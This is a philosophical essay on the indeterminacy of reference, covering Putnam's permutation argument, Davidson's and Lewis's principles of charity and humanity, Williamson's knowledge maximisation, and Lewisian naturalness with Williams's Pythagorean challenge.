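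Step 3 is also not the most natural thing to say about a language with many equally correct interpretations. Putnam's formula in "Models and Reality" was that truth is truth in all the intended interpretations. If every interpretation is as good as any other, a theory is true by that formula only if it is true in all of them, and only logical truths meet this standard. The broad causal theory is not a logical truth, so it is not true in the world that Douven asks us to consider. That agrees with the supposition at step 2, so no contradiction follows. Douven presents his conclusion as conditional on step 3, which looks too weak to support it.

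Button defends Putnam differently. He suspects that "causal" and "natural" now serve as what William James called solving names, words like "God" and "Matter" that let metaphysicians feel that their inquiry is finished. As a review of his book explains, Button argues that every proposed constraint on reference must lack empirical content, so that nothing short of magic could single out the correct interpretation. External realists believe that even an ideal theory might be radically false. Button argues that anyone who takes this possibility seriously must also worry about being entirely wrong about what words refer to. He thinks this second worry is incoherent, since we would have to use words with content to express it, and concludes that we should give up the belief that led to it.

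This defence relies on a conception of experience as something private that we could have whatever the outside world is like, rather than on the mere fact that "causes" has other interpretations. If empirical content consists only of such experience, a claim about which outside things cause our words will understandably seem to have none. A realist who thinks that we perceive cats can answer that the claim has plenty, because we can watch cats make people say "cat".

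Button replies that this only moves the difficulty to things we do not perceive, and that if our theory of perception allows for hallucination, the original doubt returns, even about cats. But a causal theorist can accept that doubt without doubting that "cat" has a definite reference. If there are cats and they cause us to use the word in the right way, it applies to them, even if we cannot rule out that we are hallucinating.

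## What different principles of charity can and cannot settle

Causation and charity are the two main candidates for what makes an interpretation correct. N. L. Wilson introduced the term "charity" in 1959, before the dispute between Putnam and Lewis, when he proposed that a proper name refers to whoever would make the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Philosophers have since used the term for several quite different principles, and only some of them give any reason to say that "cat" applies to cats and not to cherries.

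### Truth, reasonableness and knowledge

The philosopher W. V. Quine applied charity to the case of a linguist who has to translate an unknown language from scratch. He thought that if a translation has the speakers denying obvious truths, the translation is more likely to be bad than the speakers are to be silly. He saw no difference in principle within our own language, where we sometimes take a neighbour's words in an unusual sense to make the message "less absurd", a phrase that *A New Approach to Charity* quotes.

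Donald Davidson made charity central to his theory of meaning. His radical interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances, but knows neither what the sentences mean nor what the speaker believes. Someone who accepts a sentence whenever a rabbit runs past may mean that there is a rabbit and be right, or may mean that there is a hare and be bad at telling the two apart. Davidson's interpreter therefore assumes that speakers are mostly right, and looks for meanings that make most of the sentences they hold true come out true. Interpreters can judge truth only by their own opinions, so in practice they maximise agreement with themselves. Davidson later called "charity" a misnomer because he thought that finding people largely right is a requirement for understanding them at all, rather than a kindness.

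Richard Grandy argued in "Reference, Meaning and Belief" (1973) that we should not always interpret people so as to make their beliefs true. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden and Paul has never seen him. To maximise truth, we would credit Paul with a true belief about the man in the garden. It is far more sensible to credit him with a false belief about the man in front of him, because anyone in his position might make that mistake. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which we should interpret a person so that the pattern of relations among their beliefs, desires and surroundings is as similar to our own as possible.

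Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), replaced truth with knowledge in the principle of charity, so that the better interpretation is the one on which the subject knows more. His version supports Grandy's verdict on Paul for a different reason. Paul can know a fair amount about the man in view, such as that he is holding a glass, but knows nothing about the man in the garden.

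As rules for ranking interpretations, the three versions are:

- Maximise truth: the more of the sentences a subject accepts are true, the better. (For the agreement version, replace "true" with "accepted by the interpreter".)
- Maximise reasonableness: the closer a subject's beliefs and desires come to those that we could make sense of in someone with the same history, the better.
- Maximise knowledge: the more a subject knows, the better.

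### Karl

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), a response to Davidson, is the fullest early statement of the reasonableness version. Lewis imagines that we want to get to know a man called Karl, starting only with all the facts about him as a physical system, which Lewis calls P. These facts cover how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, what every particle in him is doing, his whole physical history, and what causes what. From P we have to work out three things: Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same attitudes as he would express them, and what his sentences mean. For example, we want to know whether he believes that snow is white, and whether he could use the sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay" to express one of his beliefs.

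Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, as Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which adapts the programme to AI systems. Lewis allows more evidence because he is asking how the physical facts determine the mental and semantic ones, not how anybody might find out about Karl. He uses an all-knowing interpreter to illustrate that question.

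Six principles are supposed to do the determining:

- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he and his partners in conversation keep to a convention of being truthful in his language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl wants not to say it unless there is a lion, expects others to want the same, and believes there is a lion when he hears it.
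- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform ones.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes.
- Triangle: his attitudes are the same whether we describe them in his language or in ours.

If Karl's experience has misled him, Lewis's charity requires us to ascribe to him the errors we would have made in his place, rather than as many true beliefs as possible. Lewis suggests that a single inductive method (a way of getting from evidence to belief) should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Likewise, one system of basic values should yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs. The word "roughly" allows for differences in upbringing, since Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation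 or to like raw eel.

These principles get their authority from common sense. Lewis thought that our ordinary theory of persons implicitly defines "belief", "desire" and "meaning", so nothing counts as Karl's beliefs unless it more or less conforms to that theory. Karl doesn't have to be a perfect reasoner, only rational enough to make sense. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* collects passages that show this, many of them from Lewis's letters. Lewis knew that real people cannot store or process anything as rich as the probabilities of decision theory.

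Lewis himself corrected another part of the paper in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he decides that it was a mistake to interpret Karl alone. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. It still counts as having that number there in a defective calculator, where the state has unusual effects. In the same way, Karl believes that he is a fool if he is in the state that counts as that belief under the best scheme for interpreting human beings, even if another interpretation would suit Karl better on his own.

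Looking at more people supplies more data but may still leave several equally good schemes. In 1974 Lewis held that the truth conditions of Karl's sentences don't settle the meanings of his words unless something stronger than Generativity constrains those meanings, and he thought it hopeless to deny this. He also allowed that there might be different compromises when no interpretation satisfies every principle. But he denied that two interpretations could satisfy all the principles perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. He wrote that a proof that the known constraints permit this would prove "that we have not yet found all the constraints". Lewis labelled this declaration of faith "Credo".

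### Why isomorphic copies tie

If a principle of charity scores interpretations only by which of the subject's sentences they make true and how those sentences support one another, it gives every isomorphic copy of an interpretation the same score as the original. Lewis's concession about words follows from this more general fact.

*Proof.* Which sentences the subject accepts is a matter of behaviour, so it doesn't vary with the interpretation. An interpretation and its isomorphic copy make the same sentences true, so the same number of accepted sentences are true in both. That leaves support. If one sentence supports another by entailing it, the entailment depends on all the interpretations there are, not on which one is correct, so it is the same for both. If support is a matter of probability, it depends on the possible worlds in which each sentence is true. Write $[S]_I$ for the set of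 worlds in which the sentence $S$ is true under the interpretation $I$. As Putnam's appendix showed, we can permute the things in each world separately and get a new interpretation $J$ with

$$[S]_J = [S]_I \quad \text{for every sentence } S.$$

Any probability that attaches to $S$ under $I$ therefore attaches to it under $J$, and so does any conditional probability of one sentence given another. Everything the score depends on is the same for $I$ and $J$, so they tie. ∎

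The proof applies to any principle of charity whose result depends only on the subject's behaviour and the truth conditions of whole sentences. This includes principles that count truths, reward consistency or give extra weight to firmly held beliefs.

If a speaker accepts both sentences of the theory about Nana the cat, maximising truth excludes most interpretations over Nana, the mouse and the cherry. For example, it excludes one on which "Nana" names the mouse while "cat" still applies only to Nana. But it never excludes the copies on which "cat" applies only to the cherry, however many further truths the speaker accepts.

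An interpreter who means cats by "cat" will want Karl to mean the same. Requiring agreement rather than truth does not secure this if agreement consists in believing the same propositions and a proposition is just a set of worlds, because the proof then applies unchanged. We could instead require Karl's word to apply to the same things as ours. This settles that Karl's word applies to cats, as long as our own word already does. It doesn't explain why our word applies to cats, because everyone agrees with themselves on any interpretation.

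### Davidson's acceptance of the tie

Davidson accepted that reference is inscrutable, meaning that there is no fact about what our words refer to beyond what the truth conditions of sentences require. He thought truth conditions were much more determinate. Williams writes in *Permutations and Foster Problems* that Davidson concluded in 1979 that there are no grounds for saying that the name "Londres" refers to London rather than Sydney.

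This position is less wild than it sounds, given what Davidson wanted reference for. He explained how we can understand endlessly many sentences we have never heard before with a theory that has finitely many axioms and lets us derive the truth condition of every sentence. Some of the axioms mention reference. Davidson treats reference as something theorists posit only for "stating the truth-conditions for sentences" (quoted in Williams 2012, *Davidson on reference*). Another assignment of referents that gives the same truth conditions does that job equally well.

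Williams illustrates this with a language containing one name, "Asa", and one predicate, "runs". The sensible theory has the axioms that "Asa" refers to Asa, and that a name followed by "runs" makes a true sentence if and only if the thing named runs. Now let Beth be Asa's best friend. A twisted theory has these axioms instead:

1. "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend.
2. A name followed by "runs" makes a true sentence if and only if the thing named is the best friend of someone who runs.

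So "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa's best friend is the best friend of someone who runs. If no two people share a best friend, this holds exactly when Asa runs.

One could object that the twisted theory yields only a roundabout equivalent of the right truth condition. Perhaps a good theory has to derive "'Asa runs' is true if and only if Asa runs" by steps that follow the sentence's grammar, without extra reasoning about friendship. Williams answers that this only moves the indeterminacy back to the evidence. Speakers accept "Asa runs" when Asa runs, and they also accept it when Asa's best friend is the best friend of someone who runs. The interpreter needs a reason to start from one of these regularities rather than the other. One might say that only the simpler one is a law, or that Beth might not have existed although Asa did. But the second reply fails if the permutation pairs people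 with numbers, which exist whatever happens.

Choosing the simplest theory, as scientists do, does not rule out the twisted theory, because we can make it just as short by adding vocabulary. Suppose we introduce the name "Fasa" for Asa's best friend, and the verb "fruns" for being the best friend of someone who runs. The axioms are then that "Asa" refers to Fasa, and that a name followed by "runs" makes a true sentence if and only if the name's referent fruns. Simplicity helps only if some vocabulary is privileged, and charity does not supply a privileged vocabulary.

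In *Radical interpretation and the permutation principle*, Jackman (1996) disputes the underlying premise that permuting a satisfactory theory of truth always gives another satisfactory theory. He calls it far from self-evident, because theories of truth belong to larger theories of behaviour. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the premise for granted, but it succeeds only if the larger theory includes something about particular words and things. If the larger theory connects what people do only with the truth conditions of their sentences, a permutation changes nothing in it.

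Pointing seems to help fix what a word refers to. When someone prods a ball and says "that", it is hard to believe that the word might just as well refer to the *Titanic*, but Williams notes that the permutation argument implies this once it covers such words. Excluding the *Titanic* because the speaker is prodding the ball adds a constraint on reference that does not come from maximising truth.

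Davidson treated the rival theories as theories of different languages to make them compatible. On this view, "English" picks out a cluster of languages, one for each scheme of reference. Williams objects that this leaves it mysterious why "Asa" refers to Asa in one of these languages and to Beth in another, when the speakers and their surroundings are exactly the same. He thinks Davidson might have done better to say that a theory of reference can be useful without being true.

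Davidson also compared the choice between interpretations with the choice between pounds and kilograms. Nobody concludes from the existence of two scales that weight is unreal. The comparison works well as long as reference is only a device for calculating truth conditions. It is less convincing for anyone who thinks that London is connected to "Londres" in a way that Sydney is not, since no one thinks that a box weighing 8 on one scale has any such connection to the number 8.

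In later essays Davidson gave causes a larger role, arguing that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. Quine had linked meaning to patterns of sensory stimulation, whereas Davidson linked it to external events, such as rabbits running past. An interpreter who identifies beliefs by their causes cannot find people wrong about most things. Davidson added that an interpreter who knew everything would also find us mostly right, and since that interpreter's opinions are all true, most of our beliefs are true. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn objects that if Davidson were right, traditional doubts about the external world would not arise, which McGinn finds absurd. Davidson was content to dismiss the sceptic. Lewis would have had to side with McGinn, because he was surer that a consistent theory might be false than he was of any theory of reference.

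The appeal to causes does not break the tie between copies, because Davidson matched causes with whole sentences. When a rabbit runs past, the speaker accepts "There is a rabbit". Under a permuted interpretation the sentence is true on exactly the same occasions, so its truth conditions match the causes equally well. The tie would be broken if the things "rabbit" applies to had to be among the causes of the speaker's accepting the sentence. But that is a causal constraint on words of the kind Devitt defended, and Davidson rejected explaining truth by reference and reference by causation.

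### Knowledge as a route back to causes

Maximising knowledge is more promising, because knowing something about an object usually requires some contact with it. Williamson gives the example of a man who believes he can read people's lives in their faces. He looks at a stranger and forms a long list of beliefs that are all false of her but, by chance, true of another woman he has never met or heard of. Maximising truth would make his beliefs about the absent woman, whereas maximising knowledge makes them about the stranger, since interpreting them as about the other woman would make them true but not knowledge.

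The same reasoning applies to cats and cherries. Suppose that "Nana" refers to a cherry on a distant tree and "is a cat" applies to whatever the permutation pairs with a cat. "Nana is a cat" is still true, but someone who has only ever looked at Nana knows nothing about that cherry in particular. The permuted interpretation therefore gives the speaker less knowledge than the standard one, so we should prefer the standard one.

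This works only if we distinguish knowing something about Nana from knowing something about the cherry, even when both are true in the same worlds. If we treat what is known as a set of worlds, the proof applies to knowledge as much as to truth. Knowledge therefore narrows down reference more than truth does because it requires contact with the object, which is ordinarily perceptual and causal. Williamson's version has the strengths of a causal constraint and also explains why causes matter. It shares much of the weakness too, because nobody has perceptual contact with numbers.

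Aidan McGlynn criticised the proposal in "Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization" (2012). It faces two clear difficulties. First, people can think about things they know almost nothing about, as Paul could if he had heard of the man in the garden only from a habitual liar. Second, knowledge is easier to come by when its content is weak. If we interpret "All emeralds are green" as saying that all emeralds are green or unexamined, anyone who has examined a few and found them green runs much less risk of error in believing it. We therefore need a further principle to rule out interpretations that increase people's knowledge by giving them dull and gerrymandered things to know. A defender could weigh knowledge by how informative it is about the world, but would then have to say which distinctions in the world count.

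### The umbrella

Lewis preferred to settle Karl's beliefs and desires before his language, using Charity and Rationalization, and to treat his speech at that stage as just more behaviour. Starting with thoughts instead of sentences might avoid Putnam's problem if thoughts have definite contents that words can inherit. But a very similar problem arises for thoughts, and it is in one way worse.

Suppose Ann is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her credence in rain, or how probable she thinks it is, is 0.7. The table gives the value of each outcome to her.

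| | Rain | No rain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7 |
| Leave it | 0 | 8 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 |

She takes the umbrella, and her beliefs and desires explain why. We can now replace rain throughout with the proposition that Napoleon owned an even number of hats. Ann then has credence 0.7 that the number was even. Taking the umbrella is worth 6 to her if it was even and 5 if it was odd, while leaving the umbrella is worth 0 and 8 respectively. The expected values are still 5.7 and 2.4, so taking the umbrella is just as rational as before. The mistake about what she believes and the mistake about what she wants cancel out.

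The permuted interpretation of "cat" changed what the word applies to but kept every sentence's truth condition. Here the truth conditions of the beliefs have changed, so it is no longer settled even whether Ann has a view about the weather.

One choice is very little evidence. Ann's credence rises when she hears a bad forecast, and if that credence were about Napoleon's hats, she would have to treat forecasts as evidence about hats. When Lewis stated Rationalization in 1974, he mentioned only Karl's actual behaviour. Elliott stresses that Lewis's later theory is more demanding, since the interpretation must also make sense of what the subject would do after any other course of experience.

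Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) shows that this stronger test is still too weak. He represents the subject's starting beliefs by a probability function $C$ over possible worlds, and basic values by a function $V$ that gives each world a score. An interpretation fits if, after any evidence $E$, the subject would do something that ranks at least as high as the alternatives by expected value. For a behaviour $B$, with finitely many worlds to keep things simple, that value is

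$$\frac{\sum_{w \in B \cap E} C(w)\,V(w)}{\sum_{w \in B \cap E} C(w)}$$

where $w$ ranges over the worlds in which the subject gets evidence $E$ and does $B$. Call two worlds equivalent if the subject has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Now exchange the $C$ and $V$ values of two equivalent worlds. Either both worlds belong to $B \cap E$ or neither does, so the two sums contain the same terms in a different order. The expected value of every behaviour after every course of evidence is unchanged, and the new interpretation fits exactly as well as the old one.

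For example, let $w_1$ be a world in which things Ann never sees go on much as usual, and let $w_2$ be an equivalent world in which everything out of her sight is dreadful.

| | Credence before | Value before | Credence after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$, ordinary | 0.09 | 10 | 0.01 | −10 |
| $w_2$, dreadful | 0.01 | −10 | 0.09 | 10 |

The exchange leaves the two worlds' combined credence at 0.1 and their average value at 8. But Ann now thinks the unseen part of her world is nine times as likely to be dreadful as ordinary, and she prefers it to be dreadful, though nothing she does will reveal either attitude.

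These exchanges cannot alter her credence about what she will see and feel, so on every interpretation reached this way she thinks it 70 per cent likely that she will have the experiences of being rained on. But the exchanges do not settle what she believes lies behind those experiences, and most of our ordinary beliefs are about that. Lewis admitted that his model was greatly simplified, omitting intentions and changes in basic values, for example, but he doubted that correcting the simplifications would make a difference.

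Stalnaker doubted that Lewis's answer to Putnam could be extended from language to thought without assuming that we think in something like sentences. The problem arises even without that assumption, because the exchange rearranges whole worlds and so doesn't depend on whether anything in Ann's head is structured like a sentence.

### What reasonableness brings in

Lewis's remedy was to require that an interpretation fit Ann's behaviour and also give her attitudes that we would consider reasonable for someone who has lived her life. He called such requirements principles of charity or humanity. People do not normally assume that whatever they can't see is dreadful, or hope that it is, so we should prefer the ordinary interpretation to the exchanged one, even though both fit her behaviour equally well. The same reasoning applies to the umbrella case, because it is unreasonable to regard a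 weather forecast as evidence about hats.

The principle of humanity breaks the tie because it applies to what people believe and want, not just to how their attitudes fit together. Elliott distinguishes three kinds of limit that Lewis drew from common sense. Some basic desires are unintelligible, such as wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake. Some hypotheses are not credible before any evidence comes in. And some contents are too gerrymandered to attribute to anyone as beliefs without a special reason, such as those involving "grue", a predicate that applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things not examined before then. Lewis relied on naturalness, his ranking of properties by how far they mark real similarity, for the third limit.

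Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, thinks that readers have misunderstood where naturalness enters Lewis's theory. On his account, Lewis's charity is entirely about rationality, and naturalness affects meaning only by affecting what it is reasonable to believe. If Ann has seen many emeralds, all of them green, her evidence entitles her to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that all of them are grue. Crediting her with the former belief is therefore more charitable, and her word "green" means green because she uses it to express beliefs of that kind.

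All this assumes that there are facts about what is reasonable that interpretation doesn't have to supply. Lewis said that the standards would be ours. He imagines someone protesting, "But that's only our opinion!" and asks in reply whether we had better go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a good answer for the person doing the interpreting, but it doesn't quite explain what makes an interpretation correct, since two communities with different standards might interpret Ann differently, each correctly by its own standards. To avoid this, a defender needs standards of reasonableness that hold whatever anyone thinks of them.

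Recent interpretationists, who hold that having a belief consists in having it ascribed to you by the best interpretation, have accepted this and tried to give the interpreter more to start from. Robert Williams, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), builds up content in layers. Perceptions and intentions get their content first, from the biological functions of those states. Beliefs and desires then have whatever contents would make the subject most reasonable, given those perceptions and actions, and language comes last. Adam Pautz, in "Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory" (2021), also begins with perception but takes conscious experience as the starting point. What an experience presents to us gives us reasons, and the best interpretation is one on which we respond sensibly to those reasons. Lewis had no such separate stage. In Elliott's account of Lewis's theory,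 principles of fit determine the contents of experiences and intentions along with everything else.

Fixing the content of perception first helps. If Ann's experience is of dark clouds, and the interpreter may rely on that, a belief about rain makes sense of her behaviour in a way that a belief about hats could not. But this doesn't decide between the ordinary world and the dreadful one, because Ann has the same experiences in both. That choice depends entirely on which conclusions her experiences give her good reason to draw. On either view, standards of reasonableness mostly determine the content of beliefs about things nobody has observed.

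### From thoughts back to words

Even if the principle of humanity succeeds in giving Ann's beliefs and desires definite contents, what her words refer to is still not settled. Lewis's preferred method links thought to language through a convention of truthfulness, which concerns whole sentences. Ann tries not to say "A cat is on a mat" unless a cat is on a mat. Since "A cat\* is on a mat\*" has the same truth value as that sentence in every possible world, she satisfies the convention equally well if "cat" means cat\* and "mat" means mat\*, in which case "cat" applies to cherries in the actual world.

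Humanity cannot help this time if we accept Lewis's account of content, even though it is odd to have beliefs about cherries after looking at a cat. For Lewis, the content of a belief is, in the simplest case, a set of worlds. The belief that a cat is on a mat and the belief that a cat\* is on a mat\* are therefore the same belief, so one cannot be reasonable and the other unreasonable. To use humanity here, we would have to individuate beliefs more finely, by the things and properties they are about, and explain what makes them about those things. Causal contact could be part of that explanation, as it is for knowledge.

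Lewis faced the difficulty well before he replied to Putnam. Williams (2011) recounts in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* that Lewis wrote in 1975 about grammars, which in his sense include the meanings of words. If two grammars give each sentence the same truth condition, Lewis knew of no objective sense in which a population uses one rather than the other. He thought it would be absurd to give up talk of what words mean, but he concluded that word meaning depends on how we evaluate grammars, and so is "no more objective than our notion of a best grammar".

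## Naturalness as the constraint that charity lacks

When Lewis wrote in 1975 that word meaning is no more objective than our notion of a best grammar, he had no objective way to compare grammars. Simplicity alone could not provide one, because a change of vocabulary can make almost any grammar look simple. The twisted theory about Asa, for example, was as short as the sensible one once it had the words "Fasa" and "fruns". By 1983 Lewis believed that some properties mark real similarities among things, whatever words we use. He called these properties natural and proposed that, other things being equal, our words refer to them rather than to gerrymandered ones.

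### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue", and its companion "bleen" exchanges green and blue. With $E$ for "examined before a certain date", the definitions are

$$\text{grue} = (E \wedge \text{green}) \vee (\neg E \wedge \text{blue}) \qquad \text{bleen} = (E \wedge \text{blue}) \vee (\neg E \wedge \text{green})$$

But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green in the same way:

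$$\text{green} = (E \wedge \text{grue}) \vee (\neg E \wedge \text{bleen})$$

Green is therefore simpler than grue only if we start from the ordinary colour words. Lewis thought that the two also differ in a way that doesn't depend on which words we start from. An examined emerald and a blue sapphire still in the ground are both grue, but they have no colour in common. As Lewis puts it, grue things are not "all of a kind" in the way that spheres or bits of gold are.

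Lewis held that the perfectly natural properties are the ones fundamental physics discovers, such as mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks (which have nothing to do with seeing or tasting). Any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Williams suggests measuring length by counting logical connectives. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, the definition of each has length 0, and the definition of having both has length 1.

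Lewis ranked classes by naturalness, with silver things first, then metal things, green things and grue things. He placed all of these far above the countless classes whose members are unrelated. Even an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe did not rank lowest, since he had referred to it.

In 1982 Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that he saw nothing wrong with sounding medieval, and that the view that all classes are on a par was peculiar to the twentieth century. Putnam also thought that such a ranking conflicts with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Lewis thought that physicalism supports the ranking, because physicalists take physics at face value, and physicists try to find out which properties are basic. This is a good defence of the ranking, but physicists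 don't claim that words tend to refer to the basic properties, and Dasgupta has asked why reference should follow this ranking rather than a rival one.

### Balancing naturalness against truth

Lewis credited G. H. Merrill with the idea of using such a ranking against Putnam. Merrill, who was not a realist himself, had recommended it to realists in 1980. In his version, a candidate referent is either eligible or not. Lewis preferred degrees of eligibility, because a strict ban on unnatural referents would leave us unable to use the word "grue", which we evidently can use.

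Philosophers call the resulting view reference magnetism. On this view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances fit, meaning how well it makes the speakers' total theory true, with the naturalness of what it assigns to their words. This also explains why we had words for cats and stars long before we had words for quark flavours. If "cat" referred to a quark flavour, its referent would be perfectly natural, but nearly everything we say about cats would be false.

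An invented score shows how the balance works. Suppose that the speakers accept 100 sentences, and let

$$\text{score} = \text{number of true sentences} - w \times \text{average length of definition}$$

where the weight $w$ fixes how much naturalness counts. Interpretation A makes 95 of the sentences true, and the properties it assigns have definitions of average length 4. Interpretation B makes all 100 true, but with an average length of 40. If $w$ is 0.5, A scores 95 − 2 = 93 and B scores 100 − 20 = 80. A is then the correct interpretation, and five of the sentences are false even though B would have made them true.

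So a consistent theory can be false in a world with enough things, which global descriptivism alone did not allow. In the earlier example of the lamp and the three charged particles, the theory is true only if "charged" applies to only one of the three particles. All three have the same charge, so a property that singles out one of them needs a longer definition, perhaps one that mentions its position. If naturalness counts for enough, "charged" applies to all three and the theory is false. Putnam could still add sentences about naturalness to the theory and reinterpret them, but the constraint is that the referents be natural, and making those sentences true does not ensure that.

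The result depends on the weight $w$. A and B tie when $w$ is 5/36, about 0.14. Below that, B wins and the theory is true. Lewis gives no figure, saying only that "the terms of trade are vague". To see the effect of this vagueness, we can add a third interpretation, C, which makes 97 sentences true with an average length of 10.

| | True sentences | Average length | Score at $w$ = 0.05 | Score at $w$ = 0.2 | Score at $w$ = 0.5 |
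|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 4 | 94.8 | 94.2 | **93** |
| B | 100 | 40 | **98** | 92 | 80 |
| C | 97 | 10 | 96.5 | **95** | 92 |

If nothing about us or the world settles where the weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5, A and C are both correct and B is not. Lewis was content with moderate indeterminacy of this sort. He thought the brief temporal stages of rabbits are at most a little less eligible than rabbits, so naturalness may not decide whether "rabbit" applies to rabbits or to their stages. But the weight must not be so vague that it might be 0.05, and Lewis's only reason for ruling that out is his conviction that consistent theories can be false.

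Averaging the lengths of definitions barely penalizes a single gerrymandered extension. In a vocabulary of a thousand words, replacing one definition of length 4 with one of length 40 raises the average by only 0.036. Williams proposes adding the lengths instead, so that the same replacement raises the score by 36. But the total also grows with the size of the vocabulary, so its weight would have to be much smaller.

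### Why naturalness should count

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that the naturalness constraint follows from an account of simplicity that Lewis needed anyway, so he did not add it just to rule out Putnam's interpretations. Lewis held that the laws of nature are the generalisations in the best theory of the world's particular facts, where a good theory is both simple and informative. But suppose we take a complicated physical theory $T$ and introduce a predicate "F" that applies to everything if $T$ is true and to nothing otherwise. The sentence "Something is F" is then true in exactly the same possible worlds as $T$, and it is as simple as a theory can be. Lewis blocked this trick by comparing theories only after rewriting them in words for perfectly natural properties. Once "F" is spelled out in those words, the one-sentence theory is at least as complicated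 as $T$.

Williams applies the same test to theories about what words mean. Such a theory has an axiom for "cat", and to measure the theory's simplicity we have to define the property the axiom mentions in perfectly natural terms. A theory that assigns properties with long definitions is therefore complicated. If the correct account of a language is the best theory of how its speakers use sentences, and good theories are simple, then naturalness automatically counts in favor of an interpretation. Interpretations with natural referents also have the advantage that linguists, who prefer simple theories too, can discover them by ordinary scientific methods.

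The test works well against permutations. If the shortest definition of the property of being a cat has $n$ symbols, the obvious way to define the property of being a permuted partner of a cat uses all of those and at least one more. Williams points out that this is not quite a proof, because the permuted property might have a shorter definition we haven't thought of. In some cases the two properties are equally natural. Exchanging $i$ and $-i$, for example, leaves the structure of the complex numbers unchanged, so naturalness can't settle which of them "$i$" refers to, though this much indeterminacy seems harmless.

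The history of science also offers some support. Newton's word "mass" could have referred to rest mass or to a relativistic mass that includes kinetic energy. Williams thinks we would now say that Newton was talking about rest mass all along, and that the word refers to rest mass because it is the more natural of the two. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, adds the case of simultaneity. Before Einstein, people thought that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on how the observer is moving. We think they were wrong about simultaneity, though we could surely find some disjunctive relation about which they were right.

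These cases have another explanation. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, considers the story that people once called whales "fish" and that biologists found they were mistaken. If the story is true, he suggests, speakers already meant by "fish" something like "member of the most natural class that contains these animals". Naturalness would then be part of what speakers associate with the word, and would apply only to words they use in that way. "Bachelor" is not such a word, since it would make no sense to discover that a man is not a bachelor because he lacks some hidden feature of typical bachelors. Schwarz's explanation is simple, but it presupposes that speakers can already think about natural classes, so it does not answer Putnam when the reference of every word is in question.

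### Numbers as rivals

Permuted interpretations are easy to rule out because we construct them from the ordinary interpretation. Williams's 2007 challenge uses interpretations that we can specify independently of the ordinary one, which is why Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, calls it a new sceptical argument.

Nana's theory has a model in the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in which "cat" applies only to 1. We can define this extension in a few symbols, as being identical to 1, whereas a definition of "cat" in terms of quarks, if there is one, would be enormously long. A model for everything we believe is far bigger than the one for Nana's theory, but Williams shows that a model in numbers can still be a better interpretation than the intended one.

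1. Suppose that a community's total theory is consistent and leaves open that there are only finitely many things. By a method due to the logician Leon Henkin, we can then construct a finite model of the theory whose objects are numbers.
2. We can specify the model by listing, for each predicate, the numbers it applies to. The complete list has some finite length $m$. It may be huge, but it depends only on the theory and not on what matter consists of.
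3. The length of the ordinary interpretation does depend on that. Consider a world just like ours from the quarks up, except that its "quarks" consist of smaller particles. The perfectly natural properties now belong to the smaller particles, so every definition of an everyday property gets longer.
4. We can add as many layers as we like. In some world the ordinary interpretation is longer than $m$.
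5. Both interpretations make the total theory true. In that world the numerical one is more natural, so it beats the ordinary one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ordinary interpretation has a total length of one million in our world, the numerical list has a length of one billion, and each new layer doubles the length of every definition. After ten layers, the ordinary interpretation has a length of 1.024 billion, so the numerical list is now shorter and is preferred.

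The people in such a world speak and act exactly as we do, but their word "cat" does not apply to cats. Williams calls these worlds Pythagorean. He finds it incredible that a difference far below the level of atoms could change what everyday talk is about. Our own world might be Pythagorean too, because nobody knows which of the two lengths is greater here. Naturalness was supposed to prevent radical indeterminacy, but in these worlds it rules out the right interpretation.

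The argument works only if fit consists in making accepted sentences true. Weatherson replies that Lewis's own theory requires more. Suppose O'Leary says, "The beer is in the fridge," and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. If the sentence stated a fact about numbers, hearing it would give Daniels no reason to go anywhere. Michael Morreau suggested to Weatherson that Daniels's walk might itself be a reply in sign language, also about numbers. Weatherson answers that he left with his family, including an infant, when the mayor of New York announced the evacuation of Lower Manhattan ahead of a hurricane, and that nobody would go to that much trouble to make a remark about arithmetic.

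This reply seems right to me, and it suggests that use and naturalness rule out different interpretations. A fixed list of numbers makes "The beer is in the fridge" true wherever the beer is, so it cannot explain why people use the sentence to find beer. An interpretation that explains this has to give the sentence the right truth condition. Permuted interpretations also do that, but naturalness handles those well. Williams left open whether a more complicated version of his argument could succeed against a theory like Lewis's that begins with conventions.

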